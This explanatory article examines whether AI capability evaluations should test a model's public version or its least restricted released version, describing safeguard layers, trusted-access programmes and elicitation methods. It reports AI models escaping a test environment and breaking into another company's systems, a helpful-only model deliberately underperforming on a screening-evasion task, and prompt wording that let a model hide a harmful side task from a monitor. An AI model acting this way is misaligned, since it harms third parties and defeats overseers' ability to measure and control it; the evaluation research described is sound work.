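# Which version of an AI model should be tested: the public one or the least restricted one it is released in?

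## What does it mean for one model to be released in several versions?

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could sign up for Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the company had vetted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. They differ in their safeguards. When a Fable 5 user asks for help breaking into a computer system, a separate program detects the request and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, whereas a Mythos 5 user who asks the same thing gets a reply from the new model.

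In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published that November, the two names again refer to one underlying model, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version. OpenAI does much the same under a single name. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes programmes that give vetted security researchers and life-science organisations a more permissive configuration of the model everyone else uses.

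A version is a model together with the safeguards, tools and terms of access that apply to one group of users. Companies test whether new models can help people cause severe harm, such as through a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and publish many of the results. When a model has several versions, the result can depend on which one is tested.

### The layers of safeguards

Versions with identical weights can behave differently because much of the protection is outside the weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a progress note from just before that model's release, lists as safeguards trained refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact detection of abuse. Rules about who gets access add further protection.

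Refusal training is the innermost layer. The developer trains the model on harmful and harmless requests until it refuses the harmful ones and helps with the rest. What it learns becomes part of the weights, so it is present in the model every user gets. This training is never fully reliable, and people write "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a model to help despite its training. OpenAI reported that Astra, after new training against such prompts, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

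Classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block or reroute the dangerous ones. Fable 5's new classifiers cover four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the building of frontier AI models, and distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers). In the Claude apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers trigger in under 5% of Fable sessions.

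OpenAI runs its classifiers in two stages. A fast classifier sorts messages by topic, then a slower reasoning model assesses the flagged ones and blocks those above the policy threshold. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the main model's internal activity while the model generates an answer, and can pause the output until a second check finishes. This classifier, too, is an add-on that OpenAI trains separately for each model, and the model's weights are the same with or without it.

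Some misuse can't be detected from any single message. A user can split an attack into harmless-looking steps and spread them over several sessions or accounts, a risk that OpenAI names in its account of cyber threats. The third layer, account monitoring, addresses this risk. The company looks across a user's traffic, often after the event, and restricts or bans accounts. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days for this purpose, including traffic from business customers.

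The outermost layer is the access rules. For a public version, these are little more than an account requirement and a usage policy. Programmes that give vetted users fewer safeguards, usually called trusted access, also require an application and a check on who the user is and what the work is for.

Classifiers are separate programs, so a developer can switch them off for individual customers. Access rules are meant to differ between customers. A developer could also switch off monitoring for some customers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does so for trusted users. OpenAI's access programmes keep the monitoring and still block the highest-risk kinds of help, and Anthropic's 30-day rule also covers Mythos 5. To remove refusal training for one customer, however, a developer would ordinarily have to train and run a second set of weights.

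There is an exception, though so far it has only made a model stricter. OpenAI trained a second, stricter refusal boundary into Astra's weights and turns it on for accounts that it rates as higher risk. A developer could presumably use the same method to train in a looser boundary, and then knowing that a safeguard is "built in" would no longer be enough to tell whether a customer can have it removed.

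### Five versions that are easy to confuse

| Version | Who uses it | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public version | Anyone who signs up | All the standard ones |
| Least restricted released version | Vetted outside users | The fewest that any outside user gets; refusal training and monitoring usually stay |
| Helpful-only version | The developer's testers and some outside evaluators | No training to refuse harmful requests |
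| Internal version | The developer's staff | The company's own security controls and monitoring |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Refusal training, until someone trains it away |

People most often confuse the least restricted released version with the helpful-only version, and Anthropic's own wording adds to the confusion. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026), which covers the successors Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, first says that Mythos 5.1 "relaxes certain" safeguards for vetted users. Shortly afterwards it describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, which is also how it describes the helpful-only version. The second description cannot be literally true, because Mythos 5.1 still had its refusal training. In tests that Anthropic reports in the same document, it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

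A helpful-only version is a different set of weights, which the developer makes for testing and does not normally release. In the June biology tests, Anthropic used one for expert red teaming (specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model) and for the trials with human participants. It came from an earlier stage of training than the Mythos 5 that customers received. Anthropic expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but did not compare them directly. Released and helpful-only models can score differently. On one protein-prediction test, the released Astra scored 0.40 and OpenAI's helpful-only model scored 0.35, while on a test of how coronaviruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model scored 0.45.

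A model also doesn't always have a single least restricted released version, because different versions can be the least restricted for different kinds of harm. Anthropic gave its cyberdefence partners Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, and planned a programme for biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber ones still in place.

Staff use raises a different worry, because a model can do harm on its own as well as at a user's request. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with this episode. OpenAI later ran tests and concluded that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the break-in.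 If so, models running inside the company without those safeguards did damage that the public versions would not have done. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the stored weights, required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and set up monitoring that alerts a person who can stop the work.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers that make up the model. People can then run the model on their own hardware without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or access rules, and anyone with modest technical skill can train it to stop refusing requests. For practical purposes, the public version is also the least restricted one. The question of which version to test therefore applies mainly to closed models, whose developers keep the weights and sell access.

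### What the tests and documents are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help with severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed large developers' practices in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The methods it covers range from question sets on laboratory science to simulations in which novices attempt a safe stand-in for much of an attack. CSIS adds that an impressive skill is dangerous only if it removes an obstacle for a particular actor. A lone beginner faces different obstacles from a laboratory with trained staff.

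The standard measure of that effect is uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of success. Testers give one group the model and another group only ordinary tools. In Anthropic's chemical-weapons trial for Mythos 5, seven PhD chemists used the model and three used only the internet, a very small comparison group. Uplift in written tasks can fail to carry over to the laboratory. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. It also cites a 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models that found no significant effect on completing the practical work.

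A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger protections. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. The company treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's highest threshold is "Critical". One way to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level.

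The system card is the safety and capability report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's cards cover only one new model and what it changes, while the company's separate Risk Reports assess the overall danger from all its models, taking its protections into account.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It may rest on the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards keep that ability from people who would misuse it. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report on Astra, which informed the decision to release the model, serves at least partly as a safety case. Only a summary of the report is public.

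In a third-party audit, people outside the company examine the model or the company's claims about it. Their findings depend on what the company gives them. Anthropic gives its external evaluators a version of the model with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both.

### Ability and protection

When a developer releases one model in several versions, should dangerous-capability evaluations, safety cases and outside audits examine the public version or the least restricted version that any outside user gets? This question has two parts, and an answer to one can be wrong for the other.

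One half of the question concerns ability, meaning what the model could do for a person whom nothing stops. Safeguards distort that measurement. When Anthropic ran cyber tests on Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block, the model made no progress on the tasks. This result reflected the classifiers rather than the model's ability to hack, since the same weights, under the name Mythos 5, had what Anthropic called the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

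The other half concerns protection, meaning how hard it is for a user of a given version to get harmful help despite its safeguards. A protection result applies to the version tested. In a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's classifiers and found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many different requests). An auditor can infer almost nothing from this about Mythos 5, because its users in cyberdefence do not face the cyber classifiers and its safety depends on the vetting, the monitoring and whatever refusals remain.

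Both companies already divide their testing along roughly these lines. Anthropic chooses between Fable and Mythos "depending on context" and notes which one it used. OpenAI reported that it got Astra's exploit development results through Daybreak Blue, its access route for defenders, and noted that this differs from the default configuration. The developers make these choices themselves, test by test. Their choices don't settle whether a measurement of ability should stop at the least restricted released version or extend to the helpful-only one, which no customer has, or whether each released version needs its own protection test.

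## Who gets the less restricted versions, and what is switched off for them?

Most people who get a less restricted version work in computer security, where the job involves asking for the same help an attacker would want. For example, a company may have to write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in its software to break in, and run it on its own machines to find out whether the flaw is serious.

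Safeguards that stop thieves from using a model for cyber work will often stop companies too. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. They can also block fairly innocent questions. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused to pick out interesting patterns in some new configuration options for Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code.

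OpenAI also argued in August 2026 that offensive AI abilities are spreading and that defenders should have them before attackers can use them at scale.

This case for access is strongest where attackers can already get similar help elsewhere, for example from an open-weight model, because a refusal then hinders only honest users. It is weaker for a model much more capable than anything attackers could otherwise use. Each new holder of the permissive version then adds another way for the ability to leak, and the benefit depends on how fast defenders repair what they find. The companies making the case also sell the access. The security executives who praise the programme in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) all work for its partner companies.

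### Anthropic's cyber programmes

Anthropic's first restricted release of this kind was Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, which had no public version. The company chose the users through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the initial number of partners at about 50, including large technology, cloud and financial firms. In June Anthropic announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries.

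A second programme, the Cyber Verification Program, began the same month with a wider group of users and weaker models. It gave vetted security professionals access to some of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks on cyber tasks.

Access to the less restricted Mythos models depended on the US government as well as on Anthropic's own vetting. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5 when it came out on 9 June. The US government then put export controls on both Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic prepared to restore Fable 5 worldwide, according to the technology news site DIGIT. With the government's approval, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Its September successor, Mythos 5.1, was also open only to US organisations at first, according to Anthropic's *Made with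 Fable 5.1*.

On 6 October Anthropic opened its Mythos models to applicants in the Cyber Verification Program and divided the programme into three tiers. It added Mythos 5.2 in November. The help page with the terms, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes each tier by the work it permits.

Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and people who hunt bugs for rewards. They need a paid account and a government photo ID, must describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Organisations go through business verification instead and have no default limit on their number of users.

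Red Team Access is for teams that find weaknesses in systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. It lets them develop exploits and offensive tools. Only organisations with evidence of real work in the field qualify, and each can have up to 75 users. A testing firm might show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. An in-house team must document its employer's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance.

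Specialized Access lets users research the most severe attack techniques and run tests on systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that move money between banks. It allows 25 users per organisation. Applicants have to list the work they can't do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, since most operators are expected to manage with Defense Access.

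Some of the vetting relies on the applicant's word. For the two upper tiers, an organisation attests that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's software enforces other conditions. For instance, if a customer on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds the user limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until the number of users comes down.

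All three tiers change only the cyber safeguards. The biology safeguards stay on, and Anthropic's usage policy applies in full. The programme also prohibits some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), extortion and physical damage. Approved users can still encounter refusals and classifier blocks, even for work their tier allows.

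Approval normally covers only work on the customer's own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a second approval. Under the standard arrangement, clients receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and clients never send prompts to the model or see its raw output.

The terms don't include the classifier settings for each tier. A tester with a Defense Access account can find out what that account will do, but would have to guess at the settings for the tier above. "Mythos 5.2" is also too vague a label for a test report, because customers get the same weights through three cyber tiers and a biology programme.

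The public version also keeps changing. Fable 5.1 can search for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's earlier safeguards had restricted. Anthropic expected this change to cut interventions per session by about 60% for Claude Code users. Fable 5.1 still redirects exploit writing, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and the scanning of compiled programs for flaws to an Opus model. As the public version permits more, trusted users gain less from the special one, even if the trusted programme stays the same.

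### Anthropic's biology programme

In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards entirely. By September it had a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, whose participants would use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities". This wording suggests that some biology protections remain, though Anthropic doesn't list them. All safeguards in other areas stay in place.

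The first participants had enrolled by September, and Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 in November.

The programme matters to working biologists because they still can't get much of what they need from the public model. Anthropic has narrowed Fable 5's biology classifiers since the launch, and they now trigger 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, so a student can get answers from the newest model on most topics. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 after that change, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, so a drug developer usually can't get an answer from the newest model.

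Anthropic's 2026 rare-disease grant programme is a smaller route to less restricted access. Scientists who won grants could use Opus and other models that the company had approved for biology, and Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. These exemptions are presumably few, and Opus is less capable than Mythos. But a full list of the versions that outside users get would need to include them, and they don't appear under a separate model name.

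### How long Anthropic keeps the traffic

By the autumn, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule had exceptions.

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts and answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible customers in the Cyber Verification Program who already had such an agreement can keep it for internal use of that model until a new system is ready. An eligible customer with Red Team Access could therefore have relaxed cyber classifiers and leave Anthropic no stored traffic to search afterwards. Anthropic could still block requests as they arrive, but it would lose most of its ability to look for patterns in past requests. For cyber misuse, this combination may be a better candidate for the least protected released version than the tier name alone would suggest.

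The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the traffic in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, and Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on it there. If the monitoring flags something, the customer does any human review by default. This should work reasonably well against an outsider using a stolen account, because the customer also wants to catch that person. It offers less protection if the misuse comes from the security team that would review the flag.

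The Cyber Verification Program normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support. For now, only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme on Bedrock.

### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, and by May it had three levels. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals, and a small group responsible for critical infrastructure could use a preview of another model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

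OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. The first asked for a working exploit, with documentation, for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The default version blocked the request or offered something safer, such as a program to check whether a system was running the vulnerable software. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on.

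The second request asked the model to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and suggested ways to check for the flaw without exploiting it. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking live targets, tested it on a local service, broke in and retrieved information about the machine. The request, as OpenAI printed it, does not show who owns the target. OpenAI says its safeguards still block attacks on third-party systems, credential theft and deploying malware. At this level, much of that protection must come from what OpenAI already knows about the account, because the wording of a request reveals so little.

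Anthropic's Mythos models share their weights with the public version, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive on security tasks. OpenAI said the preview was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and might not beat it on every cyber test. Still, anyone testing GPT-5.5 with its classifiers off would have been testing a different model from the one these customers used.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with adjusted safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds the specially trained cyber models. Individual adults can apply for Blue, while Red is for approved businesses, with a few exceptions for individuals.

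The safeguards that apply depend on the model as well as the tier. Under the OpenAI terms in force in late November, Blue customers get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models. On GPT-6 Astra, they normally get standard safeguards, and get reduced refusals only if their organisation also has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red in every case.

This affects how to read the exploit-development scores that Astra got with Daybreak Blue access. In September, OpenAI planned to open the model's advanced cyber abilities to Blue customers after a first group of testers had access. By late November, most Blue customers would not have had the configuration behind those scores. A test report that names only the access tier can go out of date within weeks, so it also needs the date and the actual settings.

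All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Customers who connect to GPT-6 Cyber through their own software must do so from approved network addresses. Approval for a tier takes effect only after an administrator enables access. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the user must then turn on a setting that is off by default, so one person can use both the public version and a less restricted one within the same hour.

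Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which customers have to arrange separately. If a customer uses zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires an additional set-up called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI also forbids customers to resell their access or build it into products for others.

Press accounts sometimes make these versions sound less restricted than they are. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* described OpenAI as giving vetted researchers and partners "unrestricted access". But OpenAI states in its terms that Daybreak doesn't remove all safeguards or refusals, and that some can still apply under Red.

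The two companies' positions have also partly reversed. In May, The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* called Anthropic the more restrictive because it limited Mythos to about 40 organisations while OpenAI was building a broader programme. By December, independent researchers could apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 with some cyber safeguards relaxed, but they could not ordinarily get reduced refusals on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's individual tier excludes offensive work, though, so its programme isn't necessarily looser overall.

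OpenAI can also tighten the safeguards. For users it rates as high-risk, it turns on Astra's stricter refusal setting and monitors more of the surrounding conversation, so they get a more restricted version than the public one they signed up for. If a tester's account were rated high-risk, perhaps because of the tests themselves, the results would make the ordinary public version look safer than it is.

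### Life sciences at OpenAI, and Google

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers "a less restricted version of our services" to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI reviews their governance, biosafety and security. On the application, it also asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. These conditions test whether the applicant is a credible laboratory. An outside evaluator can learn little from them about which answers become available afterwards, and would have to use the version to find out.

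In April 2025, Google offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, to selected organisations for research. Google promoted the model's up-to-date threat information and ability to analyse incidents. This is a form of specialised access, but a specialised model does not necessarily have weaker safeguards than the public one.

### Government versions

The US government is both a gatekeeper and a customer in these programmes. Government red teams can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access with much the same evidence as a company's in-house team, and OpenAI has a separate application form for governments. Other arrangements are not part of the programmes, and outside evaluators may be unable to examine them.

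In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. It said they refuse less often when working with classified material. Like GPT-5.5-Cyber, they were built for a particular group, so test results for the public model may not apply well to them.

Anthropic has granted selected agencies exceptions to its usage policy, for instance to analyse foreign intelligence. Such an exception changes what the customer may do under the contract, but not necessarily the model's weights or classifiers. If those stay the same, a capability test would give the same result before and after the exception.

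The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 was mainly about such terms. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work at the end of that month. It said it would keep control of its safeguards and would not supply models with guardrails off or without safety training. If OpenAI holds to that, the Pentagon's version is not the helpful-only one, but the public can't check which refusals or classifiers OpenAI has adjusted.

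### The versions side by side

The table lists the main versions of the two companies' recent models as of late 2026. It leaves out the government models, whose settings are not public. "Standard" means the safeguards an ordinary user gets. The rows aren't ranked by restrictiveness, because a version can be looser in one subject and stricter in another.

| Version | Who can get it | Cyber safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
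| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Standard | Standard |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Defense Access | Vetted individuals and organisations | Reduced for defensive work | Standard |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access | Vetted organisations, up to 75 users | Reduced for authorised attacks and exploit development | Standard |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Specialized Access | Organisations reviewed with the US government, up to 25 users | Reduced furthest, for tests of critical systems | Standard |
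| Claude Mythos 5.2, life sciences | Vetted life-science users | Standard | Reduced for professional research |
| GPT-6 Astra, higher-risk account | Users whom OpenAI rates as higher risk | Stricter than standard | Standard |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, default or Daybreak Blue | Anyone by default; approved defenders for Blue | Standard | Standard |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Reduced | Standard |
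| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | Reduced, on a specially trained model | Not reduced by Daybreak |
| OpenAI life-science access | Selected institutions | Outside the programme's scope | Reduced; details not public |

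## How do testers measure abilities that a model is trained to withhold?

When a model declines a test question, the scoring program usually marks the answer wrong. A model that could explain something dangerous but refuses therefore gets the same score as a model that doesn't know. This happened with gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. On written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the version trained for release scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to make better use of a web browser, and the copy scored above the expert baseline of about 20% (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

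Testing a trusted-access version removes only part of this problem, because the model still has its refusal training.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. Testers can use a version trained not to refuse, correct the score for refusals, give the model better prompts and tools, or train it further on the task.

### Helpful-only versions

The most direct method is to train the model to stop refusing. OpenAI made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss by adding a stage of reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that earn a reward. OpenAI rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

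Developers use a helpful-only version for some tests and the ordinary model for others. Anthropic ran its automated CB-1 tests, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, on a helpful-only Mythos 5 because the ordinary model tends to refuse some of them. It could run its AI research tests and most of its CB-2 tests on the ordinary model without refusals. For Astra, OpenAI used a helpful-only model in biology tests for its highest threshold, Critical, because it has trained its models to refuse in many of those areas. The released Astra did better than the helpful-only model on the protein test, and OpenAI sensibly reported the higher score.

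A helpful-only version can also withhold abilities. Anthropic checked for this by having another of its models, Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 test transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate errors or low effort. Of these, 1,700 came from biology tests of the helpful-only Mythos 5. A researcher then read the nine transcripts that scored above a low cut-off.

Two of the nine came from a task that involved getting a virus's DNA past DNA suppliers' screening. In its reasoning, the helpful-only model decided not to try too hard. In six others, it considered refusing but then did the work. In the last, it decided against a trick that would have inflated its score.

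Anthropic called the behaviour unintended and said it added some uncertainty to the biology results. It thought a significant effect was unlikely, partly because the model generally did the work anyway and pointed out the weaknesses in what it produced. An expert working with the model would also notice the hesitation and could overcome it. Several of the most important results came from tasks that aren't harmful in themselves, where the model has little reason to hesitate.

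These are fair points, and eight transcripts out of 1,700 is a small share, but the grader could only find hesitation that showed in the transcript. If the model had put in less effort without saying so, its answer would have looked like an ordinary weak one.

### Correcting the score

Testers can also leave the refusals in and adjust the score afterwards, which takes less work. OpenAI does this for the biology tests it uses for its High threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

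One of these tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the practical know-how people normally pick up in a laboratory. OpenAI's threshold is 80%, the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is taken as the group's answer. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% when refusals and "safe completions" (replies that give some harmless information without fully answering) are counted as successes.

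These percentages imply that Astra got about 38 questions right, declined 16 and got 6 wrong. Testers could score that result in three ways:

- Refusals count as wrong: 38 of 60, or 63%.
- Refusals are left out: 38 of 44, or 86%.
- Refusals count as right: 54 of 60, or 90%.

The first method puts Astra well below the threshold and the other two put it above, although all three use the same answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, leaves refusals out.

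Counting the 16 missing answers as wrong assumes that Astra knew none of them, and counting them as right assumes that it knew them all. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest. That could be wrong in either direction, because models tend to decline the more dangerous questions, which may be harder or easier than average. To reach 80%, Astra would have needed to get ten of the 16 right. Random guessing among four options would have got about four right, for a total of 70%. Testing a helpful-only version on the same 60 questions would make these assumptions unnecessary.

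OpenAI deliberately chose the highest figure as a conservative upper bound. This makes sense for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, because it errs on the side of caution. But it works badly for comparing models, because extra refusal training can look like extra ability. A model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI says that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training.

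The choice of method doesn't change whether Astra passes the other three tests for the High threshold. The middle column below is calculated from the two scores OpenAI published, by dividing the raw score by the share of questions Astra answered.

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 86% | 90.00% | 80% |
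| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 60% | 63.11% | 31% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 57% | 63.46% | 36.4% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41.36% | 43% | 45.37% | 54% |

The virology test has 322 questions, some with images, and gives credit only if the model picks every true statement and no false ones. TroubleshootingBench uses laboratory procedures that scientists wrote up from their own work and that are not available online. ProtocolQA asks how to fix errors in published procedures. For all three tests, the threshold is roughly the score that the top fifth of human experts reach.

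Astra passes two of the four tests on raw scores and three on adjusted scores. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, and said laboratory studies with human participants might change that conclusion. OpenAI also suspects that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench have become too easy to be informative, and may retire both.

Of the four results, refusals cast the least doubt on the ProtocolQA one, because Astra stays below the threshold even if every question it declined is counted as correct.

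### Better prompts and tools

A model can also score badly because the tester asked in the wrong way or left out a tool it needed. No scoring rule can correct for this, because the model did try to answer.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a test's results. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could do an ordinary job and a harmful side task together without being caught by a second model that could read its reasoning. Mythos 5 succeeded in almost none of its attempts. Anthropic then used an automated search to find extra wording for the prompt, and the success rate rose to 9.2%. The new wording mainly stopped Mythos 5 from mentioning the side task in its reasoning, which is how it had been getting caught. Training Mythos 5 on successful examples helped less than the new prompt and made it decline the side task more often.

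A prompt that recovers a withheld ability in one model can fail on another. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues told several open-weight models to give wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then tried to recover the right ones. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Mistral reached 68% after further training, so it did have the knowledge, and a tester who had tried only worked examples would have badly underestimated it.

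Tools also help with some tasks and not others. The biology version of gpt-oss improved mainly because it could browse the web and its refusals had been removed. In hacking challenges, browsing helped very little. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

Testers can also give a model repeated attempts at the same task. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. Whether success after that many attempts counts as an ability depends on the attack. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer can keep trying after hundreds of failures, but an intruder in a live network would probably be noticed long before then.

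### Further training

The most expensive method is to train the model on the dangerous task. The gpt-oss study is the best-documented example from a large developer. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so the team wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then played that attacker, using the company's own training methods. After removing the model's refusals, they trained one copy on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges, giving it a browser and a command line.

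The biology copy improved substantially but still scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. The team used a helpful-only version of o3, so refusals didn't lower either model's scores. On tests that SecureBio ran, the two models performed about equally on average.

The hacking copy scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. On simulated company networks, every model in the study scored 0% unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues give a plausible explanation. The original never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed for general reasons that a short course of specialised training doesn't fix, such as poor use of time and giving up too early.

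OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. This contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The study may still have missed some ability. The team used a fairly small set of training data and basic tools, and an attacker could train the model on some of the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The cyber findings also became dated quickly. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its own set of hacking challenges because they were too easy for its models.

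An attacker with far less money can still remove a lot of protection. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that measures how much more dangerous an open-weight model becomes without its safeguards. They first estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities":

effective dangerous capabilities = accuracy on proxy questions × rate of compliance with harmful requests

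The safety gap is a model's score after its safeguards are removed minus its score before. The score is the share of proxy questions the model gets right multiplied by the share of harmful requests it complies with. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right and complies with 10% of the requests. Its score is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 90% and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, the score becomes 0.63 and the gap is 0.56.

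To measure accuracy, the toolkit uses nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer, even if the model would have written a refusal. To measure compliance, it uses a separate set of 1,111 openly harmful requests, and another AI model judges the replies.

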